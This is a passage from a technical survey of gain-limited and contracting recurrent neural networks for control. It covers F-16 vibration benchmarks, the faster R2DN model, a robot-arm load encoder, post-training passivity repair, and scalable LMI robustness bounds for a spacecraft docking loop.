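They tested gain-limited RENs on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker on the wing vibrated the airframe, and the models had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. All models had about 118,000 parameters. To measure sensitivity, they used gradient ascent to search for the two inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. This search gives a lower bound on the true gain. The results for acyclic RENs were as follows.

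| Limit on the gain | Largest gain found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

For the tight limits, the search came within about 12% of the guarantee, so the guarantee is not very pessimistic there. The limits reduce accuracy, and a limit of 10 nearly doubles the error compared with no limit.

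In a separate test, adversarial perturbations of length below 0.05 produced gains of 980, 290, 37 and 8.6 in four models. The first two gains presumably belong to an ordinary recurrent network and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers), which were both very sensitive, and the last two to the RENs with limits of 40 and 10. A perturbation of length 0.05 can change the output by 49 at a gain of 980, but by only 0.43 at a gain of 8.6.

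The RENs typically had about a tenth of the ordinary recurrent network's sensitivity on the F-16 data and about a hundredth on a second benchmark, an electronic circuit. With a loose limit, they were also slightly more accurate than the LSTM. None of the experiments trained a passive REN, so they did not test its practical value.

#### A controller without a loop around the network

In one control design, which Revay and colleagues adapt from linear control theory, any contracting REN keeps the system stable, however large its gain. The controller runs a model of the machine alongside the machine itself and passes only the prediction error to the REN. The REN's commands affect the machine and the model equally, so they cancel out of the prediction error and the REN never receives the effects of its own output.

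This relies on an accurate linear model of the machine. In one example, the command had to stay between −5 and 5 while disturbances ranged up to 10. A linear controller responds in proportion to every disturbance, so the limit forced it to respond weakly even to small ones. The controller with a REN removed small disturbances quickly and weakened its response only to large ones.

### Faster successors and a test on a robot

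Solving for w at every step is slow on graphics processors. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) sets D₁₁ to zero and replaces the activation σ with a whole feedforward network whose gain is at most 1, such as a stack of sandwich layers. The model is then a loop between this network and a linear system. By the small-gain test, the model is contracting if the linear system's gain from the network's output to the network's input is below 1.

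That condition is less strict than it looks, because training chooses both parts. If a loop meets the condition only after the signals between its parts are rescaled, the rescaling can be built into the weights.

Across five tasks, R2DN ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than a REN of similar size. On the F-16 data, a step took 12.6 microseconds instead of 283. R2DN was slightly less accurate than the REN on that data and on CIFAR-10 images read one pixel at a time, but better at estimating the state of a chemical reaction model. The models tested were contracting but had no chosen gain limit. Barbara and colleagues also derive a gain-limited version and leave an extension to passivity for future work. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) instead reduces the size of the state.

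Schulze and colleagues used a REN with a gain limit of 0.5 as an encoder on a real robot arm carrying an unknown load. The encoder turns recent joint positions, speeds and torques into ten numbers that describe the load, and the controller uses these to plan its torques. A low-pass filter in front of the encoder weakens fast disturbances. With a 2 Hz cutoff, the filter passes about 14% of a 5 Hz disturbance and 4% of a 10 Hz one, which reduces the bound on the encoder's response in the same proportion.

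The comparison was with an LSTM encoder behind the same filter. The arm picked up a 3 kg dumbbell and then a 2 kg one, with and without artificial disturbances at 5 and 10 Hz. The table gives each error as a percentage of the error of a controller that does not adapt to the load.

| Measure | REN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, no disturbance | 78% | 45% |
| Velocity error, no disturbance | 88% | 149% |
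| Velocity error, with disturbance | 116% | 665% |

Without disturbances, the LSTM kept the arm closer to its planned positions but moved it much less smoothly. Under disturbance, the arm's acceleration with the LSTM reached 1,680% of the reference level, while the REN maintained its tracking performance except for a moderate rise in velocity error.

The proven bound covers only part of this result. It limits how far a disturbed measurement history can shift the ten numbers. If the rest of the model is Lipschitz in those numbers, it also limits the shift in the predicted torques along a fixed motion. On the real arm, changed torques change the motion, which changes the next measurements. Schulze and colleagues state that they have no stability guarantee for the complete loop.

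### Repairing a model after training

A REN has its guarantee from the first training step. Xu and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*, instead train an ordinary network to predict how a system's state changes, then look for the smallest change to its weights that makes them satisfy an LMI for the desired property. They then freeze the weights and retrain the biases to recover the lost accuracy. The certificate stays valid because it depends only on the weights.

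Their example is the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The network had one hidden layer of 16 units and 128 weights. It followed the oscillator closely after ordinary training, but they could not certify it as passive with the LMI, and the best indices they could obtain were about −0.08 and −0.13. They report positive indices of about 0.00001 after a weight change of total length 1.44. In their plots, the model with retrained biases again follows the true motion.

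The reported indices cannot be right for the method as printed. Xu and Sivaranjani require the supply rate to be non-negative at every instant, rather than in total over time. Their output is the system's state, and at any instant two runs can have any combination of differences in state and input. The input difference Δu can therefore point in the opposite direction to the output difference Δy, so no such system, including the oscillator, is passive in this sense.

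The theorem has the same problem. Its conclusion must hold for every combination of Δy and Δu, so the supply rate's matrix cannot have a negative eigenvalue. For one input and one output with indices δ and ν, this matrix has rows (−δ, ½) and (½, −ν). When both indices are near zero, its eigenvalues are close to ½ and −½, so no choice of weights can satisfy the printed LMI. The software presumably solved a different inequality or returned a point that does not satisfy this one.

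Adding a storage function would fix the definition, because it allows the supply rate to be negative temporarily, as in the REN. The separation of weights from biases would still work, but the example is not evidence that the repaired network is passive.

### Bounding the whole loop

The small-gain test reduces a network to one number, and the passivity test reduces it to two. An LMI for the complete loop includes every neuron but becomes too large for deep networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, by Zichen Wang, Seiler, Dullerud and Hu, presents an intermediate approach for a linear system in a loop with a feedforward network and an uncertain component, such as a thruster whose strength is not exactly known.

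The method splits the large LMI into two, one for the network and one for everything else. Let Δξ be the change in the signals that determine the network's input and Δw the change in its output. The network's LMI guarantees that

ΔξᵀY₁Δξ + 2ΔξᵀY₃Δw + ΔwᵀY₂Δw ≤ 0

for three matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, and the other LMI uses this inequality as its only knowledge of the network. If the matrices are unrestricted, the split loses nothing. The small-gain test corresponds to Y₁ = −I, Y₃ = 0 and Y₂ a multiple of the identity. General matrices can treat directions differently, and Y₃ can carry information about the direction of Δw as well as its size, as the inner product does in passivity.

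To keep the network's LMI small, the method first chooses Y₁ and uses a fast gain estimator, such as ECLipsE, to find multipliers for every layer except the last. A recursion then condenses these layers into matrices of fixed size. The size of the remaining LMI depends on the widths of the last two layers and on the rest of the loop, but not on the network's depth. For one test loop with 100 layers of 50 units, this reduces the LMI from 5,004 rows to 104.

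Fixing Y₁ in advance makes the result more pessimistic, so the algorithm improves the result in rounds. It optimises Y₂, Y₃ and the last layer's multipliers with Y₁ fixed, then optimises Y₁ with the others fixed, and starts again with new multipliers for the earlier layers. It stops when it has proved the desired gain or after ten rounds. If it fails, a valid proof may still exist.

The table compares the best bound from each approach. The first six rows are artificial loops with 50 units per layer.

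| Loop | Full LMI | Reduced LMI | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state system, 60 layers | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| One-state system, 100 layers | Out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One-state system, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state system, 60 layers | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| Five-state system, 100 layers | Out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| Five-state system, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
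| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

Where the full LMI is solvable, the reduced LMI gives a result within 1% of the full one in the artificial loops shown and within 7% for docking. It took about as long to run as the small-gain test. Its advantage over that test is larger for the five-state system, where describing the network by a single number discards more information about direction.

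The most realistic case is docking, in which a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another under a standard linear controller, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units adds a correction. Each thruster's strength may differ from its nominal value by up to 5%. The bound limits how far a disturbance in thrust can change the spacecraft's relative position and velocity. The reduced LMI has 266 rows, compared with 522 for the full one. This saving is much smaller than for deep networks because the network is wide and shallow.

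The same LMIs also prove incremental convergence: without outside disturbances, any two runs of the loop approach each other. It is tempting to conclude that the loop settles at a fixed point, but *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* gives a counterexample,

xₜ₊₁ = (0.5 + βₜ)xₜ + b,

where βₜ is 0.2 at even times and 0.1 at odd times. The constant b is the output of a network with zero weights and a bias, and βₜ is the uncertain component. The distance between two runs shrinks by a factor of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 every two steps, and the LMI holds. For b = 1, however, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

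The alternation comes from the changing βₜ. If βₜ stayed at 0.2, every run would converge to 1/0.3 (about 3.33). The paper also rules out such alternation when at least one run converges to a point, because incremental convergence then takes all the others to the same point. A designer who needs a spacecraft to come to rest at the dock must therefore show separately that some run comes to rest there.
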